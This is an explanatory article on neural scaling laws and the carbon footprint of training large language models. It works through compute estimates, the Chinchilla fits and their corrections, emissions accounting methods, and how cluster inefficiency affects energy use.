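# Neural Scaling Laws and the Carbon Footprint of Training Large Language Models

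## What training compute is and how it turns into carbon

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and repeating that step produces sentences, computer code or answers to questions. Training sets the network's internal numbers, which for the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The carbon footprint of training is the greenhouse gas emitted by generating electricity for those chips and by manufacturing them.

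Neural scaling laws are regularities in how a model's errors shrink as the model, its training text and the arithmetic used to train it grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with from 768 adjustable numbers to 1.5 billion and found smooth trends, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The laws matter for carbon because arithmetic takes energy. A scaling law can predict how much arithmetic a given improvement takes, but the footprint also depends on how much improvement developers decide to pursue, which the law can't predict.

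### Parameters, tokens, loss and FLOP

Parameters (N) are the adjustable numbers that training sets. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Tokens (D) are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model processes in training. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2, in natural-logarithm units, means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

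A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training compute (C) is the total number of FLOP in a training run. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed.)

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, so N and D alone almost determine C. Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies each of its parameters by an input number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. This computation, called the forward pass, produces a prediction.

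Training then works backward from the error to find how each parameter should change. At every layer this backward pass computes how the error depends on the layer's inputs, because the layer below needs that result for its own calculation. It also computes how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which gives the correction to apply. Each of the two is a matrix product of the same size as the forward one and costs another 2 FLOP. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on scaling models of Earth-observation data, sets out the sum for a single layer: 2 forward plus 4 backward makes 6. Over all parameters and tokens,

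C ≈ 6 × N × D

For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The 6ND rule goes back to Kaplan and colleagues. It leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. That computation grows with the length of text the model handles at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, put attention at typically less than 10% of total compute for the models of its day. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in detail for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND figure. Errors of that size are small compared with those introduced in the later steps from compute to carbon.

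A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N should count only the active parameters, as in *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Many training runs also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts this as an additional forward pass, which raises the compute from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The repeated work uses electricity but isn't counted in 6ND, so it appears as lower utilisation in an estimate based on 6ND.

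### From FLOP to tonnes

Utilisation is the share of an accelerator's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. (An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as a GPU or Google's TPU.) Chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large distributed runs. With that number, three steps lead from compute to carbon:

- chip-hours = C ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)
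- energy = chip-hours × power per chip × PUE
- operational carbon = energy × carbon intensity

The power figure for each chip has to include its share of the power used by the rest of the server. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, so a PUE of 1.1 means that cooling and electrical losses add 10%. Carbon intensity is the emissions per unit of electricity. The result is in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (tCO2e), a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale.

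Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens takes roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation it achieves about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the run takes some 700,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for 29 days. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, which gives about 1.3 kilowatts per chip and 910 megawatt-hours for the run. A PUE of 1.1 brings the total to about 1,000 megawatt-hours. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) uses the world average of 0.445 tonnes per megawatt-hour when a model's location is unknown. At that rate, the run's operational carbon is about 445 tCO2e.

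The full footprint also includes a share of embodied carbon, the emissions from making the hardware and buildings. *LLMCarbon* (Faiz, Kaneda and colleagues, 2023) assigns the hardware's share by the fraction of its lifetime that a run takes up. If a chip is used for five years, the example run takes up the equivalent of about 16 chips' full lifetimes.

Reasonable people choose quite different values for several of these inputs. Wang and colleagues assume that an H100 draws 600 watts on average and add much less for the server, for a total of about 0.76 kilowatts per chip in an eight-chip machine. PUE varies by type of building. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes on GPU clusters cite an average of 1.14 for specialised AI data centres in 2023 and 1.43 for all American data centres. Carbon intensity varies most. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning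 Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, give 0.429 tonnes per megawatt-hour for the average data centre in 2020 and 0.088 for a Google site in Oklahoma, before crediting the company's annual purchases of renewable energy. The table changes one input of the example at a time.

| Input changed | Value in the example | New value | Operational carbon (tCO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 445 |
| Compute | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 4,450 |
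| Carbon intensity | 0.445 t/MWh | 0.088 t/MWh | 88 |
| Chip | H100 | A100 (previous generation) | 790 |
| Power per chip, with server | 1.3 kW | 0.76 kW | 260 |
| PUE | 1.1 | 1.58 (industry average, 2020) | 640 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% | 590 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 50% | 360 |

Compute and carbon intensity affect the estimate most. Carbon intensity can fall towards zero, but a developer already using a very clean grid can cut emissions only slightly more this way. PUE cannot go below 1, so the example's data centre could cut its emissions by at most another 9% by improving it. There is no comparable limit on how much compute can grow. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times as much as the example.

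Wang and colleagues rank the inputs differently, attributing 66% of the variance in estimates to the FLOP count, 27% to hardware and data-centre factors, and only 7% to the grid. Those shares follow almost directly from the errors they assumed for the three inputs (30%, 20% and 10%), since squaring these numbers gives nearly the same split. The ranking describes how wrong an estimate might be when the analyst already has a fair idea where the run took place. It doesn't measure how much carbon a developer could save by choosing another site.

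Published formulas also differ in how they include utilisation. Faiz and colleagues multiply a chip's peak power by its utilisation, as do Wang and colleagues in their main equation. Running time is inversely proportional to utilisation, so utilisation cancels out, and a badly run cluster appears to use no more energy than a well-run one. That would be correct only if a chip working at a third of its peak speed drew a third of its peak power. A chip waiting for data still draws considerable power, so assuming constant power for the whole running time is probably more accurate. The example does this, as do Wang and colleagues in their detailed calculations for single models.

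Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, which covers a family of models released in 2024, allows a partial check on these estimates. The largest model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using 30.84 million H100-hours. By the 6ND rule that is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 33%, within the usual range. Meta reports emissions of 8,930 tonnes, whereas the example's power, PUE and carbon intensity would give about 19,600. Most of the gap seems to come from server hardware other than the H100s. Meta starts from 700 watts per chip, and its total works out at 0.41 tonnes per megawatt-hour used by the chips. That is an ordinary carbon intensity for a grid, so it leaves little room for emissions from processors, memory and networking. Published tonnages for the same run can therefore differ by a factor of two depending on what is counted.

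### Two ways to count the same electricity

Meta's card also reports two totals for the whole Llama 3.1 family, 11,390 tonnes under location-based accounting and 0 under market-based accounting, for the same chips and the same electricity. The GHG Protocol, which writes some of the most widely used rules for corporate emissions reports, requires companies to report both ways. Its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) defines the location-based method as applying the average carbon intensity of the grids where a company operates, and the market-based method as applying the intensity of the electricity the company has chosen to buy, through clean-energy contracts and certificates. Meta's market-based total is zero because it matches all its electricity use with renewable energy. When matching is done over a whole year, solar power generated at noon in June can count towards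 a training run at midnight in December. The GHG Protocol proposed that large organisations should match hour by hour, from sources that could plausibly deliver to the place of use. Hourly matching drew little support among nearly 1,100 responses, and in July 2026 the protocol's standards board asked for further work on several market-based approaches. Until that is settled, two tonnages are comparable only if both use the same method.

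### A power law is not exponential growth

People often say that scaling laws make the compute for AI, or its emissions, grow exponentially. This runs together two different relations.

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor changes the other by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as compute to the power of −0.05, provided that developers split the compute well between parameters and tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. This relation does not involve time. The later Chinchilla law of Hoffmann and colleagues has different exponents and a floor below which loss cannot fall.

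A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by a fixed factor in each equal period of time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, and has increased roughly 10,000 times in total. This growth reflects how much compute developers bought, which depended on investment, the supply of chips, and their belief that larger runs would pay off. If every developer froze its compute budget tomorrow, compute per run would stop growing, but the power law would still hold.

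With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, fivefold annual growth in compute lowers the loss by only about 8% a year. A developer that wants steady progress from scale alone has to keep multiplying its compute, which explains why compute use has risen so steeply. Developers can choose not to pursue steady progress, though, and better training methods can also supply some of it.

### Three views and what divides them

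Operational carbon per run is compute multiplied by energy per FLOP and by carbon per unit of electricity. If compute per run grows fivefold in a year, the product of the other two must fall to a fifth for carbon per run to stay level. The main dispute is whether a drop anywhere near that large is possible.

One view is that training carbon will keep rising because compute grows faster than chips and grids improve. In 2022, Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, predicted instead that total emissions from training would level off and then decline by 2030 if the whole field adopted the best available models, chips, data centres and locations. Others consider the trend secondary, whichever way it goes, because training accounts for a small part of AI's emissions compared with running finished models for users.

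Four questions bear on which view is right. Has training carbon risen from one generation of models to the next? When a better method cuts the compute needed for a given result, do developers use less compute or do a larger training run? Can the electricity supply become cleaner fast enough to offset the growth in compute? And how much of the carbon comes from making the hardware, emissions that clean power at the data centre does not reduce?

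## How the Chinchilla scaling law makes lower loss cost more compute

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. Researchers developed the Chinchilla law while trying to find the split that gives the lowest loss, and the law also gives the compute needed for any further improvement.

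### From larger models to more data

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into parameters. In their fit, the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text, and stop well before the loss stops falling. Developers followed this advice with DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion), which are both much larger than GPT-3 but were trained on no more than GPT-3's 300 billion tokens.

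Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, reopened the question in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, with from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways:

- **Training curves.** They trained each of a range of model sizes four times, with schedules of different lengths, and found which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
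- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. At any one budget, loss plotted against model size forms a valley, and the bottom of the valley marks the best size.
- **A fitted formula.** They fitted a single equation for loss, in terms of N and D, to the final losses of all these runs.

The best number of parameters grows with compute C as C^0.50 when estimated from the training curves, C^0.49 from the fixed budgets and C^0.46 from the formula. The exponents for parameters and tokens sum to 1, so the two should grow in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model should be about three times as large and trained on about three times as much text.

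Kaplan and colleagues got such a different answer partly because of the learning rate, the size of the correction at each training step, which developers lower gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all their models and took losses from partway through it. A run stopped partway has a higher loss than a run of the same length with a schedule made to fit, so short training looked worse than it was. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

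Another part of the difference comes from how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers, which makes up much of a small model. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained tiny two-layer models and got an exponent of 0.74 for model size when they left the embeddings out of the count, almost exactly Kaplan's result. When they included the embeddings, the split between model size and data was nearly equal.

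### Gopher and Chinchilla at equal compute

DeepMind tested the new estimates directly against Gopher, which took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. According to the estimates, the best model for that much compute would have had 40 to 70 billion parameters, at most a quarter of Gopher's size. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

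Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and did better in 51 subjects. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of harder tasks, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%.

The comparison is imperfect. Chinchilla's training also used a different optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into corrections) and kept a more precise copy of the parameters, and these changes lowered the loss on their own in smaller tests. Chinchilla also had over four times as much training text, which was therefore more likely to include some test material. Only these two runs were comparable at that scale. However, the gap is wide, and its direction matches the prediction from the 400 smaller runs.

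On the same chips and the same grid, two runs with equal compute emit about the same operational carbon, so this improvement added no emissions. A developer could instead have used the better split to reach the same loss with less compute. By the corrected version of the law described below, a run with the best split could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives a general formula for the compute saved by moving from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's at a given budget. A developer can make this saving only once, though. After the split is right, lower loss requires more compute or some other change of method.

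### Deriving the price of lower loss

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is what people usually mean by the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens, D. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss. With these constants, Gopher's parameter term is about 0.05 and its token term is about 0.25, so adding parameters alone could have lowered its loss by at most about 0.05.

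To find the best split, suppose that a developer keeps C fixed and makes the model 1% larger. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens has to fall by about 1%. The larger model lowers the parameter term by α% of its value, and the missing tokens raise the token term by β% of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel exactly:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in the same ratio at every budget, as long as the developer keeps to the best split. Substituting D = C/(6N) into this equation and solving for N, then doing the same for D, gives

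N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

where ∝ means "grows in proportion to". Putting these back into the two terms gives the same power of C in both:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published constants, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.15.

Halving the reducible loss means halving both the parameter term and the token term. To halve the parameter term, N has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7. To halve the token term, D has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9. Training uses every parameter on every token, so compute is proportional to N times D and grows by a factor of about 91.

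Smaller cuts to the reducible loss take much less compute. A 10% cut takes about twice the compute. Doubling both the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D quadruples compute and cuts the loss by about 19%, and a tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about 30%.

These percentages apply only to the reducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues got their exponent of 0.05 by fitting the whole loss without a floor, although they knew that the trend had to level off somewhere. Leaving out the floor makes exponents look smaller than they are. Barkeshli and colleagues found that it changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two for the Pythia models, a family of openly released language models. The figures of 0.05 and 0.15 therefore describe different quantities. Under the Chinchilla law, no amount of compute can halve a loss that is already near 2, because the floor is above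 1.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

Chinchilla had 20 tokens for each parameter, and this ratio became a common rule of thumb. With D = 20N, compute depends on model size alone:

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a model ten times as large takes a hundred times the compute to train. A model with 1 billion parameters needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one with 70 billion needs 5.9 × 10²³ and one with a trillion needs 1.2 × 10²⁶. Hoffmann and colleagues projected nearly the same figures from their training curves, with 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP for 1 billion parameters and 1.27 × 10²⁶ for a trillion. If developers follow the law, anyone who judges the growth of dense models by parameter counts will badly underestimate the growth in compute, and therefore in energy.

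The ratio has held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2% for some models. The best ratio stays near 20 under all three. Some other errors affect it more, such as adding a constant to every parameter count, which makes the best ratio change as compute grows.

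An imperfect ratio also wastes little compute. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, examined the fixed-budget method, which fits a parabola to each budget's loss curve to find the lowest point. The curves aren't true parabolas, so the estimates are biased, especially when the tested model sizes are poorly centred on the optimum. Applied to the small runs that Meta used in planning Llama 3, the method overestimates the best number of tokens by about 60%. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, that mistake would waste only 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million, because near the optimum a shortage of parameters and a surplus of tokens nearly offset each other. So a developer that already splits its budget sensibly can't save much carbon by refining the split.

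The rule gives the lowest training loss for a given training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only in this sense. Developers often depart from it by training smaller models on far more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

### The corrected fit and later refits

The published constants don't match the rule of thumb. They imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a run of Chinchilla's size, whereas the training curves and the fixed budgets both gave about 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, dropped five outliers and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which give a best ratio of about 20.

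They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the values so small that the fitting program stopped before reaching the best answer. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. Their paper also reported β as 0.28, rounded from 0.2849, which alone inflates the token term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

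With the corrected exponents, reducible loss falls as C^(−0.178). Halving it takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens, or about 49 times the compute, instead of 91 times with the original exponents. Nearly all of the difference comes from β, which changed by less than 0.09. This small change almost halves the compute required because halving the loss multiplies the number of tokens by 2^(1/β). The corrected exponents have standard errors of about 0.02 each, and moving both by that much in the same direction gives a compute multiplier between 40 and 62.

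Other recent estimates mostly fall between the published and corrected figures. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the recovered data with a small neural network instead of a formula and got a compute exponent of 0.16. The network predicted held-out runs with almost half the squared error of the formula. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that both exponents are 1/3, which makes the compute exponent 1/6. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to 134 newer runs of their own at Meta and to Farseer, another team's collection of 404 runs. The multiples in the table follow from each fit's exponents.

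| Fit | α | β | Compute exponent | Compute to cut reducible loss by 10% | Compute to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 | 2.0× | 91× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 1.8× | 49× |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, neural network | – | – | 0.16 | 1.9× | 76× |
| Liu and Gore | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.167 | 1.9× | 64× |
| Videau and colleagues, Meta runs | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.162 | 1.9× | 72× |
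| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.127 | 2.3× | 230× |

In every row, a 10% cut requires roughly doubling compute, but the increase needed for a 50% cut varies almost fivefold across the fits.

Another difficulty with halving is that nobody observes the floor, E. Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula becomes inaccurate when a model has far too many or too few tokens for its size, because the formula treats parameters and tokens as if they acted separately. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k, so that L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k, which cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The change also lowered the estimated floor from 0.45 to 0.03 on the Farseer runs, whose losses are on a different scale from Chinchilla's. They don't conclude that the true floor is near zero. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to flatten out, so the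 data can't separate a constant floor from a term that is still slowly shrinking.

This matters for the price. At about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, both formulas put the best achievable Farseer loss near 0.8. Halving the reducible part would then mean reaching 0.625 according to the Chinchilla formula but 0.415 according to the coupled one, so the same phrase describes two very different improvements. Even for the same target of 0.625, the fitted constants imply about 230 times the compute under the Chinchilla formula and about 35 times under the coupled one. (On the original Chinchilla data the coupled formula does no better than the simple one, so there is less reason to distrust the 49-fold figure on this ground.)

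Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that the problem can arise without a new formula. For four sets of published runs, they fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest run in each set. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of that spread came from fitting programs that had stopped short of the best answer, as in the original Chinchilla work. But on artificial data, even two fits within 1% of the best possible one differed by a factor of 75.

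A forecast of the carbon emitted in reaching a much lower loss carries all of this uncertainty, even before accounting for chips or electricity. The 49-fold increase in compute for a halving is an estimate rather than a measurement.

### The example run in tonnes

The run of about 10²⁴ FLOP worked out earlier used 100 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens, which is close to the best split under the corrected fit. Its predicted loss is 1.96, of which 0.14 is reducible, and its operational carbon was about 445 tCO2e. Suppose the developer wants to lower the loss in three steps of 0.02 each, using the same kind of chips, data centre and grid.

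The first step multiplies compute by 2.3, the second by a further 2.7 and the third by a further 3.4. Operational carbon per run rises from 445 tonnes to about 1,040, then 2,800, then 9,500. Equal steps require ever larger multiples of compute because each one removes a bigger share of the remaining reducible loss. A run that halved the reducible loss would emit about 22,000 tonnes with the corrected exponent and 41,000 with the published one.

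The developer would have to cut emissions per FLOP by 57%, through better chips, higher utilisation or cleaner power, to keep total emissions constant over the first step alone.

### Usefulness, methods and the decision to spend

Halving the example's reducible loss takes 49 times the compute and lowers the total loss from 1.96 to 1.89, which raises the probability the model typically assigns to the right token from 14.1% to 15.1%. But loss is a poor guide to how useful a model is to its users. The corrected fit predicts losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of little more than 1%, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. Some of that gain may come from other differences in training. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would keep producing better results on real tasks, and they warned that smooth changes in loss might hide qualitative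 changes in ability. The gains can also be uneven. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks.

The constants are also specific to dense models trained on most of their text about once. They describe the loss from this initial training and don't cover later stages, such as training on tasks with checkable answers. Changing the data or the model's design changes the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget experiment on web pages and on computer code and again found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, so this split seems to carry over better than the exact amount of compute needed to reach a given loss.

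Liu and Gore argue that the exponents come from general features of current language models, such as the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, and that data and design affect only the coefficients. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing. If it is right, a better method would reduce the compute needed for every target loss by the same factor. Reducing the overall coefficient by 10% would cut the compute for a given loss by almost half, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53, but the next halving would still take 64 times as much compute. Their fixed exponents match the Farseer losses well, but so do the lower exponents in the table, and the ambiguity over the floor makes it hard to choose between them.

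Developers decide whether a lower loss is worth the extra compute, and the scaling law only relates the two. According to Epoch AI, developers have been increasing training compute about fivefold a year. At that rate, the published and corrected exponents imply that reducible loss falls by 22% to 25% a year, even without better methods.

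## The view that scaling raises training carbon faster than technology lowers it

AI chips become more energy-efficient with each generation, but training compute grows much faster. Jiang and Chen (2025) project in *Carbon Scaling* that a GPU's arithmetic speed will rise by 30% a year and its power use by 3%, so the work it does per unit of electricity will improve by about 26% a year. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued and nothing else changed, the electricity used by a frontier training run would roughly quadruple every year. Emissions per run would stay level only if the carbon intensity of that electricity fell by three quarters every year.

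Somewhat faster progress in chips wouldn't close the gap. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta gets twice the performance per watt from Nvidia's GB200 chips as from the older H100s. At its recent growth rate, the compute used in training runs doubles in about five months, which offsets that gain.

Jiang and Chen give a further reason to expect rising emissions. In their CarbonScaling framework, chips in very large clusters spend much of their time waiting for each other, so better chips save less carbon than their specifications suggest.

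### From model size to carbon footprint

CarbonScaling starts from a model size N and sets the training data at 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla law recommends. The models are mixtures of experts, and the number of experts, E, grows with the model's width. Each token passes through only one expert's worth of parameters, so training compute is 120N²/E instead of 120N² for a dense model. Training a model with ten times the parameters takes about 54 times the compute, compared with 100 times for a dense model.

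The program then looks for a way to finish the run within three months. These models are too large for one chip, so developers divide the work in several ways at once:

- data parallelism, in which copies of the model process different pieces of text
- tensor parallelism, which splits the matrices within each layer across chips
- pipeline parallelism, which puts successive layers on different chips
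- expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips

The search begins with the number of GPUs that would meet the deadline at peak speed. It simulates the possible ways of dividing the work among them and adds GPUs until one arrangement finishes in time.

CarbonScaling feeds the resulting number of GPUs, running time and utilisation into a power model. Each GPU draws static power whenever it is on, plus dynamic power that rises with utilisation. The model counts the power that idle chips waste, unlike the formula in LLMCarbon, which Jiang and Chen developed with Faiz and colleagues. CarbonScaling then adds the power of the other server parts and applies a PUE of 1.1 and a carbon intensity of 127 grams per kilowatt-hour. It also assigns the run a share of the carbon from making the hardware, which it assumes lasts five years.

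Jiang and Chen checked their new components against measurements from A100 GPUs. They report R², the share of variation in the measurements that the predictions account for, where 1 is a perfect score. For single matrix multiplications, R² was 0.996 for running time, 0.992 for utilisation and 0.868 for power. For utilisation in whole training runs, it was 0.797. The argument about large clusters depends most on this last score, which is the lowest of the four. Nobody can check the predictions for the largest models, because nobody has trained models that large.

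### A power law with an overhead

CarbonScaling's main result is a power law between a model's loss and its carbon footprint, CO:

loss = k × CO^(−α)

If carbon were exactly proportional to compute, α would equal the compute exponent of the scaling law, roughly 0.15 to 0.18 for reducible loss. Jiang and Chen find that the inefficiencies of real clusters barely change α but make k larger. At a given loss, emissions are about two to five times those of an ideal case in which the fewest possible GPUs run constantly at peak speed and manufacturing emits nothing. (The same overhead raises k by only about 11% to 33%, since k changes as the overhead to the power α.)

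CarbonScaling's overhead of two to five times is relative to an ideal case that nobody achieves. The earlier example run of 10²⁴ FLOP, with an ordinary utilisation of 40% and a normal allowance for the rest of the server, uses about 4.6 times the energy that the GPUs alone would use at peak speed. Ordinary estimates therefore already include most of CarbonScaling's overhead, and adding it to them would count the same waste twice.

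The overhead grows with model size because utilisation falls, but nearly all of the rise in emissions comes from developers' decisions to train bigger models. Between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁵ parameters, CarbonScaling's training compute increases several million times. If the overhead rose from twofold to fivefold over the same range, it would multiply emissions by only another 2.5.

The power law also depends on a low floor for the loss. Jiang and Chen set it at 0.1, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 1.69. With the published Chinchilla constants, going from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ parameters would lower the loss only from about 1.91 to 1.70, and the curve would flatten instead of following a power law. The formula is more plausible as a description of reducible loss than of total loss.

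### Smaller savings from newer chips

Jiang and Chen compared four generations of Nvidia GPUs, the V100, A100, H100 and B100. Each newer chip takes more carbon to make and, in most cases, more power to run, but a developer needs fewer of them, so the total footprint for a given model falls. It falls by less with each generation, even though arithmetic per watt improved by factors of about 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0. Lower utilisation and a growing share of embodied carbon probably explain part of this. Another part may be that halving a smaller total saves fewer tonnes.

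Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) measured the drop in utilisation directly in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*. Utilisation was 59.67% on A100s and 40.77% on H100s, with the best division of work they found for each chip. The H100 does arithmetic more than three times as fast, but the links and memory that supply it with data are only about 50% faster, so it spends more time waiting for data. At the rated power of both chips, these figures imply that the H100 did only about 24% more useful work per watt than the A100, compared with 81% more if both had run at peak speed.

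Jiang and Chen expect this imbalance to continue. They project that over eight years, chips will become about eight times as fast at arithmetic, but the links between neighbouring chips only 2.3 times as fast. Future chips would still reduce the footprint of small and medium-sized models. Above about 10¹⁴ parameters, the savings would shrink because the chips would be idle for long periods.

### Why larger clusters waste energy

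Fernandez and colleagues also measured the effect of cluster size by training a model with 7 billion parameters on up to 2,048 H100s. Each GPU processed the same amount of text per step regardless of cluster size. Each stored only a slice of the model, so it had to collect the rest of a layer from the other GPUs before computing that layer, and afterwards the GPUs had to combine their corrections to the model. These exchanges take longer in a larger cluster, while the calculation on each GPU takes the same time. On up to 128 GPUs, the chips could mostly fetch the next layer while they worked on the current one, but in larger clusters they had to wait for the data.

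When the number of GPUs rose from 128 to 2,048, the speed of each GPU fell by 37%, but its average power fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts. Sixteen times as many GPUs therefore trained about ten times as fast and used about 50% more electricity per token.

Better engineering can recover much of this. At 2,048 GPUs, Fernandez and colleagues also split each layer across small groups of chips, which raised speed by 53% for only 30 more watts per GPU. By those figures, energy per token fell by about 31%, enough to undo nearly all of the extra consumption. CarbonScaling already searches for arrangements like this, so the 50% penalty for the simpler setup shouldn't be added to its results. Cluster size matters too. Faiz and colleagues compare two configurations for GPT-3, one with about 1,500 V100 GPUs at 47% utilisation and the other with 10,000 at 19.7%. The larger cluster needs 2.4 times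 the chip-hours for the same training.

Sources also disagree about how much power a waiting chip draws. Jiang and Chen cite the small drop in power that Fernandez and colleagues measured as evidence that static power dominates. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to protect the grid from sudden swings, reports a much larger drop. When all the GPUs in a job pause to exchange data, an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds, and a job on 50,000 GPUs might go from 35 megawatts to 7.

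Both observations can be right, because much of the communication overlapped with calculation in the runs that Fernandez and colleagues measured, whereas *EasyRider* describes pauses in which calculation stops completely. If an H100 can cut its power by 80% during these pauses, static power can't be most of what it draws at full load. A chip that worked at full speed for 40% of the time and drew a fifth of full power for the rest would use 1.3 times the energy it would need with no idle time. A chip that drew full power throughout would use 2.5 times as much. CarbonScaling may therefore overestimate the energy that idle time adds in runs with complete pauses.

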